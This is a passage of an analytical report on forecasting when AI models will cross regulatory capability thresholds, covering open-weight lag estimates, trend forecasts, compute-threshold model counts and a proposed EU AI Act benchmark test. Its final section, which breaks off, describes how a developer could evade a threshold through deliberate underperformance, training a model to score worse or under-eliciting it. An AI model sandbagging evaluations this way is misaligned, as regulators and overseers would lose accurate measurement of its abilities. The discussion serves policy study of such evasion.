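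Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced such a jump. Epoch AI analyzed about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so a forecast based on that trend would have predicted this level of hacking ability that much too late. An early version of the model has no score on the general index, so a rule based only on that index could not have covered it.

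The lag between closed models and open-weight ones also seems to depend on the field. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from Artificial Analysis. The best open model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The estimated lag for cybersecurity is about twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

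The difference between the two estimates is less certain than the comparison suggests. They use different indexes, and the cybersecurity estimate dates from October 16, nearly three weeks before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The date of an estimate matters even for a single model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed.

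Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a closer comparison, using Epoch's own general index. It puts the average lag at four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Other estimates for cybersecurity are somewhat lower than Barry's. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The hacking study described by The Decoder found a lag of 5.7 months.

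| Estimate | Field | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All the estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are at least as long as the general ones, so open models probably lag further behind in hacking, but the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four months. If developers tune open models more to popular general benchmarks than to hacking tests, that could explain part of the difference.

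A general index can therefore give an estimate that is too early or too late for a threshold in one dangerous field. Suppose a closed model passes a threshold for hacking ability, and a government uses the general lag of three months to estimate when an open model will do the same. If the true lag is six months, the government will prepare three months too early, which does fairly little harm. In a field where open models lag less than they do in general, an open model would cross the threshold before the government expected it, and no one can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Measuring the field directly is safer, even though field-specific scores rest on fewer tests.

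A lag also shows only how a model compares with other models, while a threshold for a dangerous ability depends on what the model can do. Despite its lag of six to seven months, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions before the fixes had reached users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that each attack cost about $1,000.

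## Forecasts from trends, compared with what happened

The only way to fully test a trend-based forecast of when models will pass a threshold is to wait. Several forecasts from 2025 gave both a score and a date, and enough time has passed to check them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried six methods on older data, then used one of the best to predict January 2026 scores on three agent benchmarks.

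### From a date to a score in two steps

The first step fits a straight line to the general capability of frontier models over time. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model had a higher score. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts capability into a score on a particular benchmark:

capability = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-(p + q × capability)))

Substituting the first formula into the second gives an S-shaped curve of score against date, the same shape as fitting scores to dates directly. The two-step method helps because it uses more data. Few models have scores on a hard agent benchmark, but many have a general capability rating, and the second step can use all models, not just frontier ones.

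Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general capability. One was the first principal component, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, don't saturate, and almost every leading closed model has one. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which keeps changing.

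They also tried training compute instead of the date, with a correction for over-training. They used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then found the least compute that could reach the same loss. For a small model trained on a lot of text, this corrected figure is lower than the compute actually used.

The back-test divided 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

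| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted frontier scores better than compute did when the forecast used either capability measure as an intermediate step, probably because release date reflects both rising compute and better training methods. This applies only to frontier models. When the researchers predicted scores for all models directly, the typical error was 10 points using compute and 15 using release date, because many small, weak models are also new.

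The back-test covered few frontier models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues based their year-ahead forecasts on the date and Elo, the second-best combination, because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models and benchmark results are often missing.

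### The forecasts for January 2026

The three benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming; Cybench, which has tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which has open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. For the weak version, they ran 17 models on the first two benchmarks with a few simple tools and a limit of 50 messages. For the strong version, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Elicitation made a large difference even for a single model, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple tools and 62% with the best public setup. For RE-Bench, they had only weakly elicited results, which came from the evaluator METR.

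Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the actual scores and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about the year ahead. The survey covered two more benchmarks, FrontierMath and OSWorld. OSWorld tests models on simple computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Trend, weak elicitation | Trend, strong elicitation | Survey median | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
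| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The actual figures are the best known results, so they are best compared with the forecasts that assume strong elicitation. The trend forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The typical error across the two benchmarks was about 12 points, a little worse than the 9.5 points in the back-test. The survey respondents made errors of similar size in the same directions, so the trend method had no clear advantage over informed guessing.

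The forecast for SWE-bench assumed that scores could reach 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of them. A curve with a lower ceiling would have flattened earlier. But Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems alone limited the best score to 81%.

On Cybench, the forecasts for weak and strong elicitation were close, which Pimpale and colleagues attributed to how little effort anyone had yet put into the benchmark. They also warned that progress could be faster than predicted because their data came mostly from before reasoning models. Many survey respondents had a different reason to guess low, since they expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because high scores might bring more scrutiny.

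An error in the score can also be expressed as an error in the date. The trend forecast for Cybench was 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 82% in about July 2026, so the forecast was roughly half a year late. For RE-Bench, the forecast date for a score of 1 was December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 1.13, though on only five of the seven tasks. This was about a year earlier than forecast but still within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans nearly eight years, so it was likely to contain the result but is of little use for planning.

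The choice of elicitation mattered even more than the errors in the trend. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with weak elicitation. If a capability threshold doesn't specify how to run the test, the forecast date for crossing it could therefore vary by almost two years.

The survey also asked about capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated its models' risk in four areas on a four-level scale from low to critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each area would move up a level during 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three moved up. If these probabilities were right and the events were independent, all three would move up about 12% of the time, so the result is only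 weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risks. Their written reasons are more informative. Many didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training in biology or chemistry, and by the end of the year GPT-5.2 seemed able to. The fourth area, persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025.

### FrontierMath and 18 months of forecasts

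Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Todd, a writer on AI, also scored forecasts made as a member of an expert panel from August 2025. Three of the five fell within the ranges Todd had given. The other two were much too low:

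| Benchmark | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, so the 94% reached in 2026 was a surprise. Part of the surprise probably comes from a change in the benchmark. No model could score 94% on the flawed first version, so that score must come from a corrected one, where the 40% from the end of 2025 corresponds to about 70%. Progress in 2026 was therefore large, but not as large as a rise from 40% to 94% suggests. Todd's forecast was still too low, because models passed 32% a year earlier than forecast on any version of the benchmark.

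Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully understood how scores rise on an S-shaped curve. At the low end, equal steps in capability multiply the score by roughly the same factor, so moving from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects that much progress to add two points each time will predict a rise from 10% to only 12%, instead of 20%.

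These forecasts aren't independent tests, because nearly all of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue. Someone who guessed right about that would have done well on most of them. The survey respondents, who predicted FrontierMath almost exactly, expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts may be less accurate when progress slows.

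Forecasters did worst on a question with no trend to extend. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Some thresholds for dangerous abilities also depend on whether a model can do something no model has done before. A benchmark trend might show that models are improving at related tasks, but not how hard the new task is.

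### The index trend and its break

A general index avoids some of these problems because it doesn't saturate when a single test does. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated this rate by fitting a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, using data from September 1, 2026. For models without reasoning, the rate is only about 6 points a year.

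A trend can forecast badly when methods change. If extended, the older line would reach 150, GPT-5's score, in about June 2027, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 22 months earlier. In late February 2025, the line's 90% interval for the next non-reasoning record was 130 to 140. In April, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 147, above that range. The interval accounts for noise in the scores and uncertainty about the slope, but it assumes that the same kind of progress continues.

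Epoch AI could separate the two trend lines only once it was clear that reasoning mattered, and the date of the break depends on the analysis. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put it in April 2024, with the general index rising about 8 points a year before and 15 after. It also found that the time horizons METR measures began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The later *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a break in four measures, including time horizons and a combined math index, and found one in the general index and some of the others. This agreement makes a real change in pace more likely than a quirk of the index, but the measures aren't fully independent because they cover many of the same models.

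The newer line has also had a mixed record since Epoch AI fitted it. At the end of August 2026, it was at 165, while the best model in the data was still Claude Fable 5, released in June, with 162.5. That gap could have looked like a slowdown in progress. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The line that week was at 168, with a 90% interval of about 164.5 to 174, so the score was at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend.

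One record at the edge of a 90% interval is not enough to establish a new break in the trend, because some results should fall there even if the trend line is correct. A second model near that level makes a fluke less likely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these two as the top models on the index. Hong also tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A forecast of the index can therefore be right, or even too low, without showing when a model will be able to do a particular job.

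### Turning points into months

The table shows how many months a straight trend on the index takes to reach a threshold.

| Distance to the threshold | 10 points a year | 14 points a year | 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 points | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| 40 points | 48 | 34 | 24 |

The first row also shows the effect of an error in level. If the best model's score is 5 points too low, or the threshold is 5 points too high, the forecast at 14 points a year will be about four months late, whether the threshold is near or far. An error of this size is quite possible, since Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of about 3 points on either side, and turning on thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.4 points in an earlier version of the index.

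The further away a threshold is, the more an error in the assumed pace shifts its forecast date. If a forecaster assumes 14 points a year and the true pace is 20, the forecast will be five months late for a threshold 20 points away and ten months late for one 40 points away. A forecaster still using the old pace of 6 points a year would expect the 20-point threshold to take 40 months instead of 12. Missing a change in pace can therefore make a forecast less accurate than any plausible error in measuring today's models would.

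Errors in level and pace can also add up. If the true distance is between 15 and 25 points and the pace is between 14 and 20 points a year, the crossing could come in 9 to 21 months. That range is useful for deciding whether to start preparing this year, but it is too wide for choosing the month in which a rule should take effect.

Even a perfect trend line couldn't give the exact date when a model will cross a threshold, because record scores rise in steps. The 13 reasoning models that set records came out 53 days apart on average, and the longest gap was 104 days. The largest step, from o1-mini to o1, was 6 points, or about five months of progress on the trend. If a threshold falls within such a step, the crossing date depends on when one company releases one model. Companies also use their models internally before release, so a forecast based on public scores predicts when outsiders will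 be able to see a crossing, which may be later than the crossing itself.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite accurately from smaller training runs, but loss often doesn't determine scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in 2024. The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability the model gives to that answer. Whether the model gets the question right also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

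Suppose a question has three options. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and the wrong ones 35% and 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 45% but one of the wrong ones 50%, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer is lower. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, and those changes are much less regular than the change in loss.

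Many researchers have fitted scaling laws directly to benchmark scores, but only a minority of these fits extrapolate reliably, according to a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a formula will work for larger ones.

Patel and colleagues measured how well a model predicted each token of an expert's written solution, rather than whether it could solve the problem itself. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. This could help forecasters with very hard benchmarks, where weak models all score near zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

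The researchers calculated ten statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top five guesses. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare words or to places where the model was unsure. They tested the resulting 80 measures, which they called proxy metrics, on 18 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks in math, science and programming. For each test, they used four of the benchmarks to choose or combine the measures, then ranked the models on the other two.

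| Method | Average correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Best three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

A correlation of 1 means the predicted and true rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The low correlation for ordinary loss fits the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss on text can score very differently on benchmarks, depending on their training data.

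The proxy metrics also helped predict how a model would score later in its training. Across an 18-fold increase in compute, the prediction error was about half that of existing methods. If this held for much larger models, a developer could check a model after 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP and estimate its abilities at 10^25 FLOP. The method requires the model's probabilities for each token, so outsiders could apply it to open models but usually not to closed ones. Developers are therefore best placed to make such forecasts, which could be useful if a law required them to assess a model before training finished.

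### How many models will pass a compute line

Regulators who use compute thresholds need a different forecast, of how many models a threshold will cover, so they can hire enough people and avoid burdening developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast this number for the years to 2028.

The forecast started with the total computation available for AI. A published projection had it growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. Averaging the two, with three times as much weight on the first, gave a factor of about 4.1 a year. The forecast assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models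 for users.

They then used the pattern from 2017 to 2023 to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the largest model in the data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models with at least a tenth of its compute accounted for 90% of all training compute that year. Broadly, the models in each tenfold range of training compute together used about ten times as much as those in the range below.

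| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 figures are Epoch AI's estimates for publicly available models. To get from 30 models above 10^25 FLOP to 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release an average of about three a month. Kumar and Manning expect the number of releases to rise each year, so the pace should be lower at first.

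A simplified version of their method shows why. If each tenfold step in size has exactly ten times as much compute, the number of new models above a threshold in a year is:

number = (1 / s) × ln(M / X)

Here M is the compute of that year's largest model, s is that model's share of all compute used to train released models, X is the threshold and ln is the natural logarithm. If s is 15% and M is 10 times X, about 15 new models pass the threshold that year. If M then grows fourfold each year, about 25 new models pass it the next year and 34 the year after. The number of new models rises by about nine each year, so the cumulative total grows at an increasing rate.

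The result depends heavily on s, the largest model's share, which was 15% in 2022 but 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Using 46% instead of 15% lowers the first year's count from 15 to 5. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50% when they tested the method on past years. They expect more developers to train models at the largest scales, which would lower the share and raise the count.

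They also forecast how many models would fall under a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The simplified formula gives a similar answer. M / X is always 10 under such a rule, so the number is about 2.3 / s, or 15 when s is 15%, however large the models become. The steady count follows almost directly from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models as they did before 2024, so it isn't separate evidence that they will.

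The counts for the fixed thresholds are probably too low. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or were expensive to train, and it misses a larger share of smaller models. This will matter more for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the largest training runs move further above it. If the largest training run grew 4.1 times a year from Gemini Ultra onward, it would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, nearly 6,000 times the threshold. Many models just above 10^25 FLOP would then not be notable enough for the database to include.

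The number of models a law covers could also differ from the number above its threshold. The AI Act doesn't apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU, and it may not count image or video generators as general-purpose. But companies that modify an existing model could take on duties of their own, which would add to the total. This forecast will be harder to score than a benchmark forecast because many leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. A count in 2028 will consist largely of estimates, so models close to a threshold could fall on either side.

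A moving compute threshold would keep a regulator's workload steadier, but it also depends on disclosure. To know whether a new model is covered, a developer would need to know the compute of the largest training run in the world, which a competitor may be keeping secret. The threshold could also rise while the developer's model is still in training. A threshold relative to the capability of the best models, like the definition in Article 3(64) of the AI Act, would also move, but outsiders could check it.

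## A benchmark test proposed for the EU AI Act

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a test to fill the gap in the AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities". Anyone with access to a model could run it. The test combines the model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, using the same principal component analysis as Ruan and colleagues, and compares that number with the score of a reference model, an existing model chosen to set the threshold. The Joint Research Centre published the proposal in October 2025 as an external study, so it is not Commission policy. The study does not settle whether the Act allows regulators to classify models this way.

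### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, for example with more than 100 citations, and that test either general abilities or a skill the other benchmarks don't cover. If developers are to test their own models, they need access to all the questions. Running a benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 in fees and take one skilled person no more than three days. Regulators should drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score.

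The suggested basket has six benchmarks. Four are question-and-answer or short programming tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval. The other two evaluate agents. To keep costs down, developers would run only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a reduced version of MLE-bench, which has machine-learning engineering tasks.

Some benchmarks in this basket quickly became outdated. The study describes HumanEval as plausibly saturated by May 2025, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in 2026, partly because of contamination. Public questions make self-testing possible but leak into training data more easily. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep some test questions hidden to check for such leaks.

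### From 33 models to one formula

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so it includes no agent tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues collected scores for 33 models and calculated the first principal component, which they interpret as general capability. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval - 5.25

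The weights differ mainly because the models' scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. For example, a point on GPQA-diamond adds more than a point on HumanEval because scores are closer together on GPQA-diamond. After adjusting for spread, each of the four benchmarks has between 23% and 26% of the total weight. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of about zero.

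The table shows eight of the 33 models, with benchmark scores in percent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.993 |
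| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | -2.658 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.763 = 1.984

3.27 × 0.551 = 1.802

2.30 × 0.662 = 1.523

1.98 × 0.884 = 1.750

These add up to 7.059, and subtracting 5.25 gives 1.81. The table lists 1.83 because the published formula uses rounded weights. Rounding usually makes little difference, but it gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below the 0.99 threshold, which is based on GPT-4o's own score. A regulator would have to publish the weights to more decimal places.

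Nine models in the full table score at least as high as GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, a plain average of the benchmark scores, which selects the same nine models in this table. The more complicated method therefore adds little here, and companies and courts would find an average easier to understand.

The test and the compute threshold give different results for several models. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well over the legal threshold but below the benchmark line. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B are over the benchmark line, although both used less than 10^25 FLOP. Because a benchmark test would supplement the compute presumption, it could bring these two models under the law, but it would not automatically release Llama, and Meta would still have to contest the presumption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines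 for GPAI Models*, developers can support such a challenge with benchmark results or scaling laws, but their obligations remain in force while the Commission reviews it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored badly because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, may have had a similar problem, since it scored 81% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests. The table also puts Llama 2 7B slightly ahead of o1-preview on the hardest math problems, which is almost certainly wrong. The researchers filled in a few missing scores with statistical estimates, and one of those may have caused this error.

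Such errors also affect other models, because the formula's weights come from the whole table. They may help explain why the first component accounts for 69% of the variance, compared with nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' data.

### What the reference model decides

The choice of reference model affects the result far more than the choice between the formula and an average. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 2.099, four would qualify, and with o1-preview only two. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and note that by July 2025, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They leave the decision to the enforcement authority, which would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations in deciding how far down the benchmark ranking "most advanced" extends.

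A reference model has practical advantages over a number alone. If the regulator replaces a benchmark, it can test the reference model on the new one and recalculate the threshold. The threshold is also easier to understand, since many people have used GPT-4o, while 0.99 is hard to interpret on its own.

But an error in one model's score then changes the threshold for every model. If GPT-4o had scored five points higher on GPQA-diamond, the threshold would have been 1.16, and Qwen2.5 72B would have fallen below it. A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, and OpenAI has released several versions under the name GPT-4o. A regulator would need to specify an exact version and keep access to it, or choose an open-weight model that anyone can preserve.

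### Cheap tests first

To spare developers of weaker models the full set of tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps, with cut-offs they describe as illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the combined score.

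In the table, 19 of the 33 models stop at the first step. The study doesn't make clear whether a model stops at the second step if it misses either cut-off or only if it misses both. If it has to miss both, Llama 3.1 405B would continue to the third step, because it missed the cut-off on GPQA-diamond but just passed on math. The ambiguity doesn't change the final result in this table, since none of the nine models at or above the line misses any cut-off.

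Suppose a model with uneven abilities scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, and 95% on both MATH level 5 and HumanEval. Its combined score would be 1.91, higher than DeepSeek-V3's, but the assessment could end because the model missed the GPQA-diamond cut-off by one point.

### Robustness tests

In an annex, Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data in several ways and checked whether the models stayed in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings. The noise figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

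| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise of 2.5 points added to scores | 0.97 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study gives both) |
| MMLU-Pro removed | 0.91 |
| GPQA-diamond removed | 0.93 |
| MATH level 5 removed | 0.92 |
| HumanEval removed | 0.93 |
| Any two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

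They call the analysis preliminary but conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. The tests show that the broad ranking doesn't depend much on any one benchmark or on a few of the models. But most pairs of models in the table are far apart, so a high tau is easy to achieve, and tau doesn't measure how often a model ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

In a rough check using the published formula, independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark changed the combined score by about 0.13. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below the line, so noise of that size would put it above the line about 35% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, which is above the line, would fall below it about 19% of the time. However, the same noise left 98% of all model pairs in the same order.

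Removing a benchmark can also change a model's legal status. Without HumanEval, Mistral Large scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, whether the remaining three benchmarks keep their weights or count equally. The same is true of GPT-4o mini without MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be saturated, so retiring it on schedule could have brought Mistral Large into the regulated class.

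The noise in these tests was random, but many real errors push all the scores in the same direction. Five extra points on all four benchmarks would raise the combined score by 0.51 and put Llama 3.1 405B above the threshold. Training on similar tasks could produce such a gain, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for other models. Test settings can matter even more. Turning on thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's math contest score by several times more than any noise the researchers added.

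The tests also don't cover new model series with unusual profiles. The researchers removed models at random from a single table, so models similar to the removed ones usually remained. A series trained mainly for science or for long agent tasks might combine strengths and weaknesses in a way none of the 33 models does. The formula would still give it a score, but that score might not be comparable to GPT-4o's. A better test would leave out all the models from one developer, recalculate the weights without them, and check whether the formula still classifies them correctly.

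### The ceiling

The maximum score, for a model that answers every question correctly, is 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 - 5.25 = 4.90. By early 2025, o3-mini's score was already more than halfway from GPT-4o's to this maximum.

Once several models score at least 99% on all four tests, their combined scores will fall between 4.80 and 4.90. The formula will still show that they are far better than GPT-4o, but it will barely distinguish them from one another. If a regulator set a new threshold at 4.85, a model could fall on either side depending on three or four questions on GPQA-diamond. Such a small difference is not enough to identify the "most advanced" models, as the Act's definition requires.

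The benchmarks lose much of their value well before the proposed saturation rule would remove them. On HumanEval, the three highest-ranked models in the table scored 97%, 95% and 94%, so the rule would keep the benchmark, although Hobbhahn and colleagues doubt that it still separates leading models. Errors in the answer keys could also keep models below 99%, and the rule might then never apply. The proposal would let the regulator lower the assumed ceiling in such cases.

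### A legal line that moves

The study's main proposal for dealing with saturation is to update the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, possibly with help from a group of experts. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks and set the threshold between the weakest model it counts among the most advanced and the strongest model it doesn't.

The technical part looks manageable. At the proposed cost limit, testing 33 models on one new benchmark would cost at most $33,000 in fees. The regulator might need to test fewer, since the ranking barely changed when the researchers removed 20 models from the table. A bigger problem is that scores from before and after an update would not be comparable, because new benchmarks change the weights. To follow a trend across updates, the regulator would have to test some models on both versions.

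The legal side of updating the test is harder. The Commission amends the Act's thresholds through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law. If each update required one, the European Parliament and the Council would have three months to object and could extend this to six. One update might then take effect just as the next was due. The Commission could avoid this delay by fixing the general method in law and leaving the benchmarks and reference model to guidelines, but developers might then question whether a number in non-binding guidelines can impose duties on them.

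Developers would also struggle to plan, because before a training run they can't know the model's scores or the threshold that will apply when it is finished. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing each new reference model in advance and judging each developer's model by the threshold in force on the day it was released.

A moving threshold also releases older models from the rules. If the reference model changed from GPT-4o to o1-preview, seven of the nine models in the class would drop out, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing them fits the Act's definition, which concerns the most advanced models, and keeps the workload manageable. But those models would be as capable of causing harm as before. The case for releasing them is strongest if defenses have since improved, which a ranking of models does not measure.

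Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had an easier task in this respect in their companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, because it concerns the Act's lower level, where a model counts as general-purpose based on what it can do rather than how it compares with the leading models. They designed their approach to remain relevant for about two years, four times the interval between updates in the benchmark proposal.

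Another option is to base the trigger on a broader index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adds harder benchmarks as models improve. Refitting the data shifts the scores, so a rule could cover models that score at least as high as a named reference model in the same version of the index, instead of setting a fixed number. Refitting could still change the order of closely matched models, and the law would depend on a private organization's choice of benchmarks. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, proposed that AI companies commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 on the index.

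### Deliberate underperformance

A legal threshold gives developers a reason to want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could get them. It could train the model to do worse, either on everything or only on the test where a worse result would lower the combined score the most. It could also underelicit the model by testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability.

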